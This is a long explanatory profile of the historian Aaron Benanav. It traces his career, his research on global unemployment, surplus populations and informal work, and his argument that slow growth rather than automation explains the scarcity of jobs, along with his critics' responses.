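# Aaron Benanav: historian of unemployment and critic of automation theory

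## Who is Aaron Benanav, and what has his career been?

Aaron Benanav is an American historian and social theorist, and an assistant professor in Cornell University's Department of Global Development. He studies why so many people around the world cannot find the steady jobs they need, and what sort of economy might serve them better. In his best-known book, *Automation and the Future of Work*, published in 2020 by the left-wing publisher Verso, he argues that slow economic growth, rather than rapid technical change, explains why good jobs are scarce.

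The book found readers well beyond universities. Benanav's *Curriculum Vitae* lists ten translations, from Spanish to Korean, along with his articles in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Part of the book's appeal is his position in the debate over robots and jobs. He shares the alarm of the writers he criticises, who think there are too few jobs for too many people, but he rejects their explanation. One of them, Nick Srnicek, wrote a warm blurb that Benanav reprints on his home page, *A new framework for a multi-dimensional economy built around human complexity*. Blurbs are advertising, so a hostile review may be better evidence of interest in the book. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Swan Song of the Ultraleft*, finds its economic logic defective and its politics remote from reality, but considers its topics important enough for a review that takes 45 minutes to read.

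Understanding Benanav's career requires distinguishing *unemployment* from *underemployment*. *Indicator 8.5.2*, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, defines unemployed people as those of working age who have no job, have recently looked for one and could start if offered one. A man who sells phone chargers at a traffic light while hoping for a factory job is not unemployed under this definition, because he has work. He may well be underemployed, which means having work with too few hours, too little pay or too little security because no better job can be found. Official statistics often capture only the shortage of hours. The Botswana Labour Market Observatory, for instance, defines "time-related underemployment" by insufficient hours of work.

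The charger seller is probably also in *informal work*, meaning work outside labour law, social insurance and official registration, such as street vending or casual day labour. UN News (2026) reports that about 186 million people worldwide are unemployed, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force, while around 2.1 billion work informally. Some informal workers make a decent living, and not all of them are effectively unemployed. Still, they outnumber the officially unemployed by more than eleven to one, and much of Benanav's research concerns people who are not counted as unemployed.

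*Deindustrialization* is a fall in manufacturing's share of total employment. It can happen even while a country's factories produce more goods every year. According to figures that Balakrishnan quotes from Benanav's book, manufacturing employed 22 per cent of American workers in 1970 and 8 per cent in 2017. Even in Germany, which is known for its industry, the share fell from 29 to 17 per cent.

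### Chicago, Los Angeles and the campus occupations

Benanav did well at maths and chemistry at school, but an older friend introduced him to philosophy, and he enrolled in the "Great Books" programme at the University of Chicago. He graduated in 2005 with a BA in history, with honours. According to a January 2021 profile in the New Statesman, his teachers there included the heterodox Marxist historian Moishe Postone. In April 2019, Benanav gave a paper on the end of work at a conference in Chicago in Postone's memory.

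At Chicago he also met editors of *New Left Review*, a London journal of left-wing politics and theory. According to the New Statesman, this contact eventually led him to graduate school at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Robert Brenner and Perry Anderson, two historians with long ties to the journal, taught. Brenner had called the slowdown of the world's advanced economies since the early 1970s the "long downturn", and Benanav's later explanation of job scarcity starts from that idea. Anderson had edited *New Left Review* for many years. Both men advised Benanav, Brenner as chair of his dissertation committee and Anderson as a member. Benanav published his first piece in the *Review* at the end of 2007 and received his MA in history in the spring of 2008.

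After the financial crisis hit, the University of California announced deep cuts and higher tuition, and students across the system responded with strikes and occupations of campus buildings. Benanav helped to organise the protests. "Our slogan was: Occupy Everything," he told the New Statesman, adding that Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality in New York, "came out of" the California movement. He was a participant, and the profile cites no one else in support of that claim.

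Benanav told the writer Maxwell Neely-Cohen, who interviewed him for *The Believer* in December 2020, that the occupations were "a real political education", both in how hard it is to change anything and in the joy of taking part. He described a more specific lesson in the *New Statesman*. Activists, himself included, could list every reason why large social change was unlikely, he said, but had no answer when somebody asked what they would do if they won. Watching Occupy Wall Street fade after achieving little persuaded him that a movement must be able to describe what it wants, as well as what it opposes.

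Both conversations were around ten years after the occupations and within months of the publication of a book whose second half sketches a better society, so hindsight may have sharpened the point. He still made it in August 2026, when he told Elvander (2026), in *Yes, Let's Talk About the Cookshops of the Future*, that the 2010s had produced big movements and new left parties but no new idea of what they were fighting for. He said the excitement and frustration of those years pushed him towards his present work on life after capitalism.

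### *Endnotes*

During the same period, Benanav was writing for *Endnotes*, a journal that rarely prints its authors' names, so it takes some work to establish what he contributed.

*Endnotes* comes from a discussion group with members in Germany, Britain and the United States. According to Endnotes, the group formed in Brighton, England, in 2005. It followed a critical exchange between the British journal *Aufheben* and the French journal *Théorie Communiste*. Most of the founders had taken part in *Aufheben*, which Chuang's *Neither Prophets nor Orphans* (2025), the introduction to an interview with the group, traces to a reading group of the early 1990s. The first issue of *Endnotes* appeared in 2008. Its politics belong to the ultra-left, the strand of Marxism that distrusts parties and unions as vehicles of revolution. One of its main concerns is "communisation", a French idea from the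 years after 1968 that a revolution would have to abolish wages and money from the start, without a transitional workers' state. Another is what happens to people whom capitalist economies do not steadily employ, which became Benanav's subject.

The group omits authors' names on principle. It says it exists for frank internal argument, which it ranks above publishing and anything else that would centre an individual or collective ego, and it regards the journal as a by-product of that conversation. So it publishes under the group's name wherever it can, and the named authors it prints are typically outsiders it has commissioned.

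"Misery and Debt", published in the second issue of the journal *Endnotes* in April 2010, argues that capitalism tends to leave a growing mass of people without secure work. Its online text appears under the title *On the Logic and History of Surplus Populations and Surplus Capital*. The essay is unsigned, so its authorship is hard to establish from the journal itself. Benanav lists it on his CV as co-written with John Clegg, along with a reprint under both names in a 2014 Bloomsbury anthology of Marxist theory.

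Besides Benanav's own CV, two other sources connect him with the *Endnotes* group. The Brooklyn Rail's *John Clegg*, a contributor page at the New York arts and politics magazine, introduces an interview with the writer Paul Mattick by "John Clegg and Aaron Benanav of the journal Endnotes". IIRE's *Aaron Benanav*, a short speaker's note from his years on the Chicago faculty, calls him an editor of the journal; he spoke at the International Institute for Research and Education in Amsterdam in 2017. His CV has a heading for editorial posts but does not list *Endnotes* under it.

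The latest evidence is the August 2026 interview in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. When Elvander described him as part of the *Endnotes* collective, Benanav did not dispute this and answered partly as "we". He used the present tense for the group's study of social movements and the past tense for its old reluctance to say what should follow capitalism, a reluctance he no longer shares. He probably still regards himself as a member, though his answer would also fit someone looking back on a group he had outgrown. It is unclear when he joined, but the earliest firm evidence is the 2010 essay.

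### Posts since the doctorate

Benanav wrote most of his dissertation while teaching. From 2011 to 2015 he lectured at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he taught a course on international and global issues at College Nine, one of the university's residential colleges. A UCLA fellowship supported the writing in 2013–14. The thesis, *A Global History of Unemployment*, describes how the population that cannot find regular work has grown since the 1950s in both rich and poor countries.

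A library catalogue lists Benanav's PhD thesis under its subtitle, *Surplus Populations in the World Economy, 1949-2010*, and dates it to 2014. His CV dates the PhD to the winter of 2015, which is the better date for the degree. Both dates could be right if he submitted the thesis late in 2014 and graduated early in 2015. He stayed on at UCLA as administrator of its Center for Social Theory and History and taught a course there in spring 2016 on world history since 1760.

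He returned to Chicago that year as a teacher. Until 2020 he held a Harper-Schmidt Fellowship, a fixed-term post for recent PhDs, with the title of collegiate assistant professor in the social sciences. The job centred on undergraduate teaching. He taught "Power, Identity, Resistance" every year and in 2018 added his own course on the global history of unemployment. In 2019 he published two articles on informal work in history journals and, at the end of the year, the two long essays in *New Left Review* that became the automation book.

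He then held a research job at Humboldt University in Berlin from 2020 to 2022, coordinating a research unit within SCRIPTS, a large programme on challenges to the liberal political order. According to SCRIPTS's *Dr. Aaron Benanav*, his own project was about the economists and statisticians at international agencies who tried to extend the goal of full employment from rich countries to poor ones, and the trouble they had measuring the results. The New Statesman called this a four-year appointment. If so, he left halfway through, since his CV lists him as an assistant professor of sociology at Syracuse University, in upstate New York, from 2022. There he taught sociological theory, a graduate seminar on economy and society, and a course with the same title as his book. He was also a core faculty member of an institute for policy on autonomous systems.

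Cornell hired Benanav in 2024. His department, Global Development, is part of the College of Agriculture and Life Sciences, which fits his writing on what happens to workers when they leave the land. He spent much of his first academic year in the job on a residential fellowship in Hamburg. The New Institute's *Aaron Benanav* dates the fellowship from September 2024 to June 2025 and gives its theme as war economies and democratic planning. The author note under Elvander's interview still places him at Syracuse in August 2026, but it is out of date. His CV lists him at Cornell from 2024, and *Groundwork for a Multidimensional Economics* (2026), UMass Amherst's announcement of a talk he gave that April with his Cornell colleague Ryan Lee, also places him there.

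He also sits on the editorial board of *New Left Review*, whose editors he met as an undergraduate, and is a senior editor of the academic journal *International Labor and Working-Class History*. In 2022, he and Lori Flores edited a special issue of that journal on workers and obsolescence.

All three of Benanav's degrees are in history, though readers often group him with the economists because he argues about growth rates and productivity. He has held appointments in social science, sociology and development but none in an economics department, and the scholarly associations on his CV are for historians and sociologists. He calls himself a "historian, sociologist, and economic and social theorist". Where a labour economist would normally take the unemployment rate as given and ask what moves it, Benanav also asks who invented the measure, for what purpose, and whom it leaves out.

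That inquiry was supposed to lead to his first book, a global history of unemployment that, according to the IIRE's note, was under contract with Verso and due in 2019. The automation book came out first, and the unemployment history, which now begins in 1940, is still unfinished.

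## What did his research on unemployment find?

Benanav argues that so many people lack steady work because the number who need jobs has grown enormously since the 1950s, while demand for labour, the amount of work employers want to hire at going wages, has not kept up. He studied demand first, drawing on Marx, in "Misery and Debt" (2010). A footnote in the printed issue of *Endnotes* names him as a co-writer.

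### Marx's general law and the crash of 2008

In chapter 25 of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx set out what he called the general law of capitalist accumulation. Readers often take the chapter to be about wages. In a boom, employers hire the unemployed and wages rise. Higher wages reduce profits, firms cut back, and the pool of jobless people, Marx's "industrial reserve army", refills. "Misery and Debt" emphasises a further step in Marx's argument, in which the pool grows well beyond what employers need to keep wages down.

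At first, for example, only rich households can afford a washing machine. Better production methods lower the price, millions of families buy one, and factories hire because sales grow faster than output per worker. Eventually most households that want a machine have one, but production methods keep improving, so the factories begin to lay people off. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected new industries to hire these workers. Marx was less hopeful, because new industries adopt the labour-saving methods that older ones have already developed, and so hire fewer people for each pound invested. He had some evidence for this in the British census of 1861. Gasworks, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed fewer than 100,000 people, while textiles and metals, which were already shedding workers, employed more than a million.

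The prediction looked plainly wrong for a long time after his death, because industrial employment grew and workers' living standards rose. Benanav and his co-writers attribute this to an unusual set of products. A railway sells journeys and needs relatively few staff once it is built, whereas a car industry sells a separate machine to each household and has to keep making them. Cars and household appliances therefore absorbed huge numbers of workers, helped by state spending on roads and much else. When those industries began to shed labour in the 1960s and 1970s, microelectronics did not make up for the lost jobs, because it employed few people itself and helped other industries manage with fewer.

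This is good evidence that new labour-intensive industries are not guaranteed to appear, but weaker evidence that none will. According to the essay itself, a wave of such industries delayed the outcome Marx predicted by more than half a century.

The "debt" in the title connects the argument to the crash of 2008. As investors ran short of profitable things to build, money flowed into lending and speculation, inflating one bubble after another: Latin America in the late 1970s, Japan in the 1980s, East Asia in the 1990s, then American shares and houses. Borrowing allowed American families to keep spending while their wages stagnated, which hid how weak the economy was. Debt also made recovery harder. Slumps normally clear the way for new investment by wiping out bad assets and pushing down wages, but in a heavily indebted country lower wages lead to more defaults and trouble for the banks.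 The essay's forecast was either a series of crises or a long decline, with unemployment and poverty getting worse.

Unemployment did not keep rising steadily. Endnotes' *An identical abject subject*, a later essay that revises the theory, concedes that British unemployment had been low by European standards. It argues that governments had made it harder to live on benefits and topped up very low wages, so people took bad jobs instead of having none. That is plausible, but if low unemployment fits the theory as well as high unemployment does, the theory has to be tested with evidence on pay, hours and job security.

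### Counting people who cannot afford to be unemployed

Benanav's dissertation, *A Global History of Unemployment*, examines this measurement problem worldwide. A laid-off worker with unemployment insurance can spend months looking for a suitable job. In most countries, insurance doesn't exist or covers only a small share of those who need it, so someone who loses a job has to earn money almost at once, for example by selling chargers at a traffic light, and is no longer counted as unemployed. Two countries with equally severe job shortages can therefore report very different unemployment rates. For this reason, Benanav uses the phrase "global unemployment" only "in an approximate sense."

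Benanav instead uses *surplus population*, a term from 19th-century political economy, to group the unemployed with the marginally employed, who include people stuck in poor jobs at registered firms and the larger number in informal work. "Surplus" here means surplus to the demand for labour. "Misery and Debt" explicitly rejects the reading that the world has too many people to feed, which was Thomas Malthus's worry, because food production per person had kept rising.

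The thesis also estimates the size of this population. The estimate depends heavily on where one draws the line between having a bad job and lacking a proper one. "Misery and Debt" gives a rough idea of scale, referring to the urban writer Mike Davis's *Planet of Slums* and describing more than a billion people who move between city and country slums in search of casual work, though this describes slum life more than it measures the surplus population.

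### Three causes and one exception

The dissertation attributes the increase in the surplus population to overall population growth and an exodus from farming, which increased the supply of labour, and to deindustrialization, which weakened demand for it.

Population growth is the simplest. Modern medicine and cheaper food kept more children alive, and around twenty years later they needed work.

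Cheaper food also pushed people out of farming. Benanav calls this change the "Green Revolution", the spread of high-yielding crops and modern farming methods across the poorer world. "Misery and Debt" begins its account after the Second World War, when converted munitions factories made synthetic fertiliser. The fertiliser raised yields when farmers combined it with new seed varieties, and machinery raised the output of each farm worker. High prices during the Korean War drew peasants into producing for the market, but prices then kept falling. Meanwhile, larger families divided their land among more heirs, until many plots could no longer support a household. In the 1980s and 1990s, indebted governments cut farm subsidies as a condition of help from international lenders, which ruined many smallholders who were already failing.

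In an earlier period, factories might have employed these people. Germany, France, Italy and Japan had between 23 and 49 per cent of their workers in agriculture in 1950 and less than 5 per cent by 2000, and much of the post-war boom depended on moving those workers into industry. By the 1980s and 1990s, this shift into industry was ending in poorer countries too. Endnotes list South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Egypt among the places where industry's share of employment stopped growing or fell. This undercuts the common belief that rich countries lost factory jobs simply because poor ones gained them. Although poor countries have most of the world's industrial workers, they also have most of its people. Benanav and his co-writers, following Brenner, blame crowded world markets, in which one country's exporters could expand after 1973 only at the expense of another's.

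Most of the people industry did not hire went into services, which by the mid-2010s employed about twice as many people worldwide as industry did. Cleaners and street cooks can't easily become much more productive each year. Wages are also most of the cost of such work, so the easiest way to sell more of it is to pay people less. A shortage of jobs can therefore appear in the statistics as high employment in bad jobs.

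China is an awkward case for the argument. "Misery and Debt" held that China had created no net new manufacturing jobs between 1993 and 2006, because closures in the old state industries of the north-east offset hiring in the south. Endnotes later reported that manufacturing's share of Chinese employment, which had long been between 14 and 16 per cent, had risen to 19 per cent by 2011. That is still far below the 31 to 35 per cent that Germany and Britain had in the mid-20th century. The claim of no growth was out of date within a few years, but the broader point that late industrialisers reach lower peaks still held.

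In his dissertation, Benanav contrasts East Asia with other developing regions, calling it "the exception that proves the rule". Its labour supply grew more slowly and demand for labour was stronger, so its surplus population was smaller. The comparison supports his general picture, but it can't show how much supply and demand each mattered, because both differed from the pattern elsewhere.

### How the ILO gave up on a world measure

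Statisticians had faced this measurement problem long before Benanav did. In *The origins of informality*, Benanav (2019) uses the ILO's telegrams, working papers and conference reports to reconstruct their attempts to solve it. In 1944 the organisation had committed itself to full employment for "all peoples everywhere", and it needed a way to tell whether countries were getting closer to that goal.

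Its officials began with "disguised unemployment", an idea that the British economist Joan Robinson had introduced in 1936. Her example was a car worker who loses his job in a slump and sells matches on the street. He is working, but he produces far less than he could, and he would go back to the factory if demand recovered. The idea was harder to apply in poor countries, where a match seller had probably never worked in a factory, so economists had no clear standard to compare his output with. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed counting people who could leave a farm without reducing its output. Researchers set up experimental farms in India to measure this, but could not easily generalise from the results.

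Surveys also failed to measure underemployment reliably. In the Philippines, interviewers asked people whether they wanted more work. Many full-time wage earners said yes because their pay was so low. In the countryside, interviewers had to record many answers as "confused". Statisticians in Puerto Rico used their own judgement and classed all small farmers as underemployed. At an international conference in 1957, labour statisticians could agree only on how to count part-time workers who wanted full-time jobs. They put off deciding how to count people who worked all day for almost nothing, the group the ILO most needed to count, and in 1966 they abandoned the attempt as unworkable.

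In 1969 the ILO won the Nobel Peace Prize and launched its World Employment Programme, which was to press governments to target employment directly. But the same year, a working party under one of its own economic advisers, N. N. Franklin, concluded that the necessary figures could not be produced. A wage job comes with an employer, agreed pay and usually some records, but on a family farm everybody contributes, without a clear line between work and the rest of life. The question "Are you unemployed?" might mean little to a self-employed pedlar, and forcing the answers into categories would be "pseudo-quantification".

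An alternative emerged in 1971, when the anthropologist Keith Hart gave a talk in Sussex on "informal" economic activities in Ghana. Hans Singer and Richard Jolly, economists working with the ILO, adopted the idea for a report on Kenya the following year. The ILO could now measure the "informal sector" itself instead of trying to measure how much employment was missing. Singer and Jolly also viewed the people in this sector more favourably, arguing that most of its small businesses were efficient and profitable, and that their main problem was that much of what they did was illegal.

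Standard histories say that "informal" replaced the outdated word "traditional". Benanav accepts this but thinks it leaves out the failure that made the ILO receptive to a new term. His evidence is persuasive, particularly because the Kenya report explicitly distances itself from the language of underemployment. He then shows how the new concept came to be used in ways its creators had not intended. If informal businesses' only problem was their legal status, governments could help them by removing rules and would not need to create jobs. Singer and Jolly had wanted both legalisation and a fairer distribution of income, but in the 1980s supporters of deregulation took up only legalisation. The ILO was poorly placed to object because it had lost a quarter of its budget when the United States withdrew funding in 1977.

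The article also raises a problem for Benanav's own earlier work. If a UN agency with two decades of surveys could not separate the underemployed from the merely poor without imposing its own standard, a historian's estimate of the surplus population must impose one as well. The category can still be useful, but any total is more of an informed judgement than a count.

### Born in the city

In his other 2019 article, *Demography and Dispossession*, Benanav finds that most of the growth of the world's urban workforce outside China between 1950 and 2000 came from population growth, and less from rural migration. Many informal workers had lived in cities all their lives. He therefore disputes how typical it was for a peasant to lose his land, move to the city and find no job there, which is where many accounts of informal work begin. He uses United Nations population and urbanisation series,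 along with employment and farming data from the ILO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the University of Groningen.

He calls the process "demographic dispossession". A footnote in "Misery and Debt" had already described how people can lose their livelihood from the land without the evictions by landlords or states that "dispossession" usually suggests. Families divide their holdings over several generations until the plots are too small to live on, and the grandchildren depend on finding paid work. Benanav gives population growth a "relatively autonomous" role both here and in the spread of informal work among people born in cities. He still considers the loss of land a factor, but no longer the main explanation for urban workers.

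Demographers using other methods have reached similar conclusions. Menashe-Oren and Bocquier, in *Minor contribution of migration to urbanization in low- and middle-income countries*, find that migration played a small part between 1985 and 2015, but they studied the gap between urban and rural growth rates rather than the growth of the urban workforce. Jedwab, Christiaensen and Gindelsky (2015), in *Demography, Urbanization and Development*, compared 35 developing countries since 1960 with seven European countries during industrialisation. They found that cities in the developing countries grew quickly partly because fewer of their inhabitants died. They call the contribution of this natural growth "non-negligible", which is more cautious than Benanav's "most".

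Dividing urban growth into migration and natural increase may understate the effect of migration over two generations. If a woman moves to Lagos at twenty and has four children there, she counts as a migrant, but her children count as natural increase.

The finding also changes the theory that Benanav started from. Marx had explained surplus workers by the way capital grows, and "Misery and Debt" treated this as the main cause, although it mentioned population growth. By 2019 Benanav was treating births and deaths as a partly independent cause. In *Reserve army, surplus population, classes of labour* (2023), the agrarian scholar Henry Bernstein cites Benanav on the autonomy of demographic processes against Marx, suggesting that Marx never worked out the special law of population that he thought capitalism must have.

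### Who profits from surplus workers?

Critics of the concept question whether "surplus" is the right word for people whose work makes money for somebody else. In *Theorizing peripheral labor*, Cowan, Campbell and Kalb (2023) object to a broad body of writing that places informal workers outside capitalism. They cite the 2010 *Endnotes* issue in passing and don't name Benanav in their argument. They give the example of waste collectors, whom other scholars have called a surplus population because they have no formal jobs. The plastic these collectors gather supplies a worldwide recycling industry, and many owe money to a depot owner who sets the price of what they bring in. At brick kilns outside Delhi, workers wait out the rain without pay, which saves their employers money. Cowan and colleagues add that calling such people superfluous helps to keep their work cheap and discourages other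 workers from allying with them.

The objection mostly does not apply to Benanav's definition. He counts people as surplus because they cannot find regular work, whether or not anyone profits from what they do instead. A waste collector who would take a steady job at the going wage but can't get one belongs to the surplus population even if a recycling firm depends on her. Endnotes also say in their later essay that surplus workers need not be unemployed or unprofitable. Marx had described workers with the most irregular employment as a basis for special branches of exploitation.

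It does apply to some of the language in "Misery and Debt". The paper acknowledges in a footnote that surplus workers remain inside the economy, but its main text calls them "absolutely redundant to the needs of capital" and ends with a "surplus humanity" that states can only manage, through prisons, camps and war. A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody has any use for these people's labour. The dissertation's plainer wording is easier to defend.

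Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement is about facts, since whether a given group is cut off from profit-making has to be found out case by case. If employers turned out to be deliberately keeping large numbers of workers informal because they are cheaper that way, a shortage of demand would explain less of these workers' situation than Benanav supposes, and employers' power would explain more. Singer and Jolly raised a gentler version of this doubt in 1972, when they insisted that Kenya's informal businesses were not idle labour in disguise.

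### The unfinished history

The book meant to bring this research together has changed over time. In 2017, IIRE gave its title as *A Global History of Unemployment, since 1949*, close to that of the thesis. The new starting date of 1940 would cover the wartime planning behind the ILO's 1944 promise. By April 2020, an author note in *Phenomenal World* described the book as a second project, about post-war efforts to achieve full employment worldwide.

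Benanav's *Research* page lists the history as ongoing, without a publisher or a date. The history's main claim is that the crisis of full employment began in the poorer countries in the 1960s and spread from there to the rich ones, whereas scholars usually date it to the last quarter of the 20th century. Governments then started to encourage the kinds of insecure work that full-employment policy had been meant to abolish, which made their own unemployment figures less informative.

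Much of the dissertation's other material, on population, farming, deindustrialization and East Asia, is now part of a separate project called "A World without Work", which builds on the automation book. Benanav seems to have split the dissertation into one project on the history of measurement and another on the causes of the job shortage.

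## How did he come to write on automation, and what does he argue?

Benanav's father worked on automation in the 1980s. Investors had put money into the field expecting a breakthrough, and they left when none came. His father moved to a telephone company and then to a series of internet firms. Benanav spent his high-school summers working with him, at a different company each year because the start-ups kept failing. He told Neely-Cohen that one start-up flew whole families to Disney on a chartered jet one summer and laid off most of its programmers the next. The dot-com bubble had collapsed by 2001.

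Those summers help explain why he is wary of technology booms, but his argument about jobs comes from his dissertation, which asked why demand for labour was so weak across the world. The title "Automation and the Future of Work" first appears on Benanav's CV for a talk in Amsterdam on 7 September 2017, two days after he spoke there about demography and dispossession. Two articles under that title followed in *New Left Review* in autumn 2019. He expanded them into a book in the spring of 2020, while Chicago prepared for lockdown. In a letter to readers, also titled *Automation and the Future of Work*, his editor at Verso, Hazeldine (2020), recalls Benanav writing to ask whether Verso still existed and whether his March deadline still applied. The deadline stood, and the book came out that November.

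### The case for a jobless future

Benanav uses the term "automation theorists" for writers who hold that fast technical change is destroying jobs and will soon bring mass unemployment. The first article, *Automation and the Future of Work*, sets out their case in four steps. First, they argue that machines are already displacing workers. Second, they see this as the beginning of an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Third, they say such an economy ought to free people from toil but would ruin anyone who lives on wages. Fourth, they conclude that governments should pay everybody a universal basic income, a regular sum that doesn't depend on whether they work.

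The best-known estimate in this debate comes from the Oxford academics Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that up to 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over the next two decades. Cole (2020), in *Automation Will Create More Jobs, But Most Will Be Shit*, blames their paper for "automation hysteria". In a later study, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put 14 per cent of its members' jobs at high risk and expected another 32 per cent to change significantly.

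The automation theorists can point to evidence as well as forecasts. Workers' share of national income has been falling for decades, and employment has been slow to recover after recessions. They can also cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who argued that modern technology raised output enormously but still needed people for most kinds of work, so wages kept giving people the money to buy what the economy produced, and that nothing guarantees this will continue.

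The case is hard to test partly because it is hard to decide what counts as automation. Benanav reserves the word for machines that replace a job entirely, as they did with telephone-switchboard operators, not for machines that make each worker more productive. This distinction is hard to apply. In the book's first chapter, which also appeared in Russian as *Дискурс автоматизации* (2022), he imagines a shop where one employee watches over four self-service tills, which could mean either that the cashier's job has disappeared or that one cashier now runs several tills.

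He also points out that people predicted workerless factories in the 1830s, and again in the 1930s, 1950s and 1980s. Benanav thinks these predictions come back whenever the economy fails to provide enough jobs. He admits that earlier false alarms do not prove the latest one false, so he needs evidence about what happened to jobs.

### Output growth minus productivity growth

His main tool is the arithmetic rule that an industry's output equals its number of workers multiplied by output per worker. For small percentage changes, job growth is therefore roughly output growth minus productivity growth, meaning growth in output per worker.

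Suppose car makers produce 6 per cent more cars each year and each worker makes 5 per cent more, so the industry needs about 1 per cent more workers. If output growth then drops to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 3 per cent, the industry needs about 2 per cent fewer workers each year, even though technical progress has slowed. Someone looking only at the factory floor would see fewer people making more cars and might well conclude that automation had eliminated the jobs.

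Benanav finds this pattern in French manufacturing:

| Average yearly growth, per cent | Output | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, before | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented example, after | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| France, 1950–73 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| France, 2001–17 | 0.9 | 2.7 | −1.7 |

(The last row is off by a tenth because of rounding.) French productivity growth roughly halved, which on its own would have protected jobs, but output growth fell by much more. If productivity had kept rising at the old rate while output grew at the new one, French factories would have lost more than 4 per cent of their jobs a year.

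Other countries fit too. German manufacturing productivity grew by 6.3 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but by only 2.4 per cent after 2000, although German and Japanese firms use about 60 per cent more industrial robots per worker than American ones. Benanav thinks official figures overstate productivity growth in the United States, making it look like an exception. They show steady growth of around 3 per cent a year since 1950. Statisticians count a faster computer as if it were more computers, which produced measured growth of over 10 per cent a year in computers and electronics between 1987 and 2011, compared with about 2 per cent in the rest of manufacturing. Even on the official figures, American factories produced less per hour in 2017 than in 2010, although robots were supposed to be transforming them in those years.

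Inflation-adjusted manufacturing output more than doubled between 1970 and 2017 in the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Italy, so the factories had not simply moved abroad.

This is strong evidence against a surge of automation in manufacturing before 2017. But the arithmetic cannot explain why output slowed, because higher productivity can itself raise sales. Benanav himself says that until the 1960s, factory jobs grew fastest in the industries that were innovating fastest, so he has to explain why that pattern ended.

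### Too many factories

He draws here on Brenner's account of the long downturn. After the Second World War, the United States shared technology with West Germany and Japan to keep them on its side in the Cold War. West German and Japanese firms paid lower wages, and by the mid-1960s they were selling cheap goods in the American market. Imports rose from less than 7 per cent of the American market for industrial goods to 16 per cent by the early 1970s. American firms fought to keep their customers rather than close, and the result was *overcapacity*, meaning that firms could produce more of a good than they could sell at a normal profit.

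Overcapacity pushed down prices, and with them the return on each new factory. Firms then invested less, so output grew more slowly. Meanwhile South Korea, Taiwan and later China built export industries and entered the same crowded markets. Productivity growth held up better than output growth because any firm that stopped cutting costs risked going bankrupt. Some of the countries with the most robots, such as Germany and South Korea, have kept more of their industry, which is awkward for the automation theorists. Competition explains this too, because robots helped these countries take sales from competitors elsewhere.

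World manufacturing output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 4.8 per cent in the 1970s, 3.0 per cent from 1980 to 2007 and 1.6 per cent from 2008 to 2014. The last figure covers a few years around a severe financial crisis, so it probably exaggerates the long-term decline. The fall from 7.1 to 3.0 per cent came before the crisis, and all the figures include China's boom.

Benanav thinks services did not replace manufacturing as the source of growth because manufacturing has unusual advantages. Factories can raise output per worker year after year, often with methods that other industries can copy, and they can sell to the whole world. Most services are sold locally and, like cleaning or street cooking, are hard to make more productive. The economist William Baumol called the resulting rise in their relative cost the "cost disease". In France, service productivity grew by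 only 0.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2017. As workers moved from factories into services, French economic growth slowed from 5.1 per cent a year in 1950–73 to 1.2 per cent in the later period.

Slow growth leaves more people competing for each decent job, which mainly leads to underemployment. Benanav told the New Statesman that people work "for lower than normal wages, and in worse than normal conditions". Employers can hold wages down because somebody else will take the job.

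Benanav still treats technology as a secondary cause. The second article, also called *Automation and the Future of Work*, discusses clothing and electronics assembly, which employ huge numbers of people because machines handle fabric and tiny parts badly. If robots could do this work well, many jobs could disappear quickly, and African countries might lose their chance to start exporting such goods. Technology has already eliminated many jobs in farming, which employed most of the world's workers in 1983 and about a quarter by the late 2010s. Benanav writes that the great job destroyer of the 20th century was "not 'silicon capitalism' but nitrogen capitalism", a reference to synthetic fertiliser.

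Benanav did not rule out a much bigger technological breakthrough. When Neely-Cohen asked him in December 2020 about unpredictable breakthroughs, he replied that perhaps one was close: "Who knows? It could really happen at any time." He had already acknowledged in the book's first chapter that a general artificial intelligence might abolish many occupations at once. He thought anything less would worsen an existing job shortage without changing the basic explanation for it. His evidence therefore supports a claim about the half-century before 2020, and his forecast depends on no such breakthrough happening.

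### Basic income and post-scarcity

Benanav disagrees with supporters of basic income mostly about what it could achieve. If machines were making the economy vastly more productive, the remaining problem would be how to share the proceeds, and handing out money would be a good solution. But in a slow-growing economy, a generous basic income has to come out of somebody else's income. Businesses that expect lower profits can stop investing, and governments depend on that investment for jobs and growth. He concludes that society has to gain control over investment as well as redistribute income.

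In a later interview, Benanav and Finn's *Automation Isn't the Cause of Unemployment* (2023), he adds the more practical objection that many of the things poor people lack, such as clean water, sewers and public transport, are hard for individuals to buy.

Benanav does not oppose basic income. He told Neely-Cohen that settling for it was "not unreasonable", and he thinks it could form part of a larger change. His argument works well against the hope that basic income will lead to a new kind of society, but it is much weaker against a modest payment meant to reduce poverty. The free public services he prefers would also cost a lot in a slow economy, which is why he ties them to a change in who controls production.

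The larger change is what he calls *post-scarcity*, a condition in which everyone is assured of the goods and services needed for a free life. He took the term from the automation theorists, who expect machines to produce enough for everyone, but he treats it as a social arrangement that doesn't require full automation. He traces the idea back through Marx to Thomas More's *Utopia*, whose inhabitants have enough and know they always will. Post-scarcity would include guaranteed housing, healthcare and education. Some unpleasant work would remain, and people would have to share it fairly. He expects that people would use their free time inventively once they no longer feared for their livelihoods. He grew up on *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which appealed to him partly because its crew could explore the galaxy without worrying about student loans.

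Such a society would still need a way to decide what to produce and who does the unpleasant jobs. Benanav acknowledged in 2023 that this had yet to be worked out, and he made it the subject of his later work on a multi-criterial economy.

### What the critics said

Reviewers generally preferred Benanav's attack on automation theory to his alternative. Lordan, in *An End to Growth*, called the book a "penetrating study" of stagnation. Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) welcomed a reply to predictions of a work-free utopia but found its central argument unconvincing. Balakrishnan, in a hostile review in Sublation Magazine, objected that Benanav gives no structural reason why capitalism could not overcome its stagnation. That is a fair complaint about the 2019 articles. Overcapacity should eventually cure itself, as weak firms fail and the survivors' profits recover,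 but it has not done so in fifty years.

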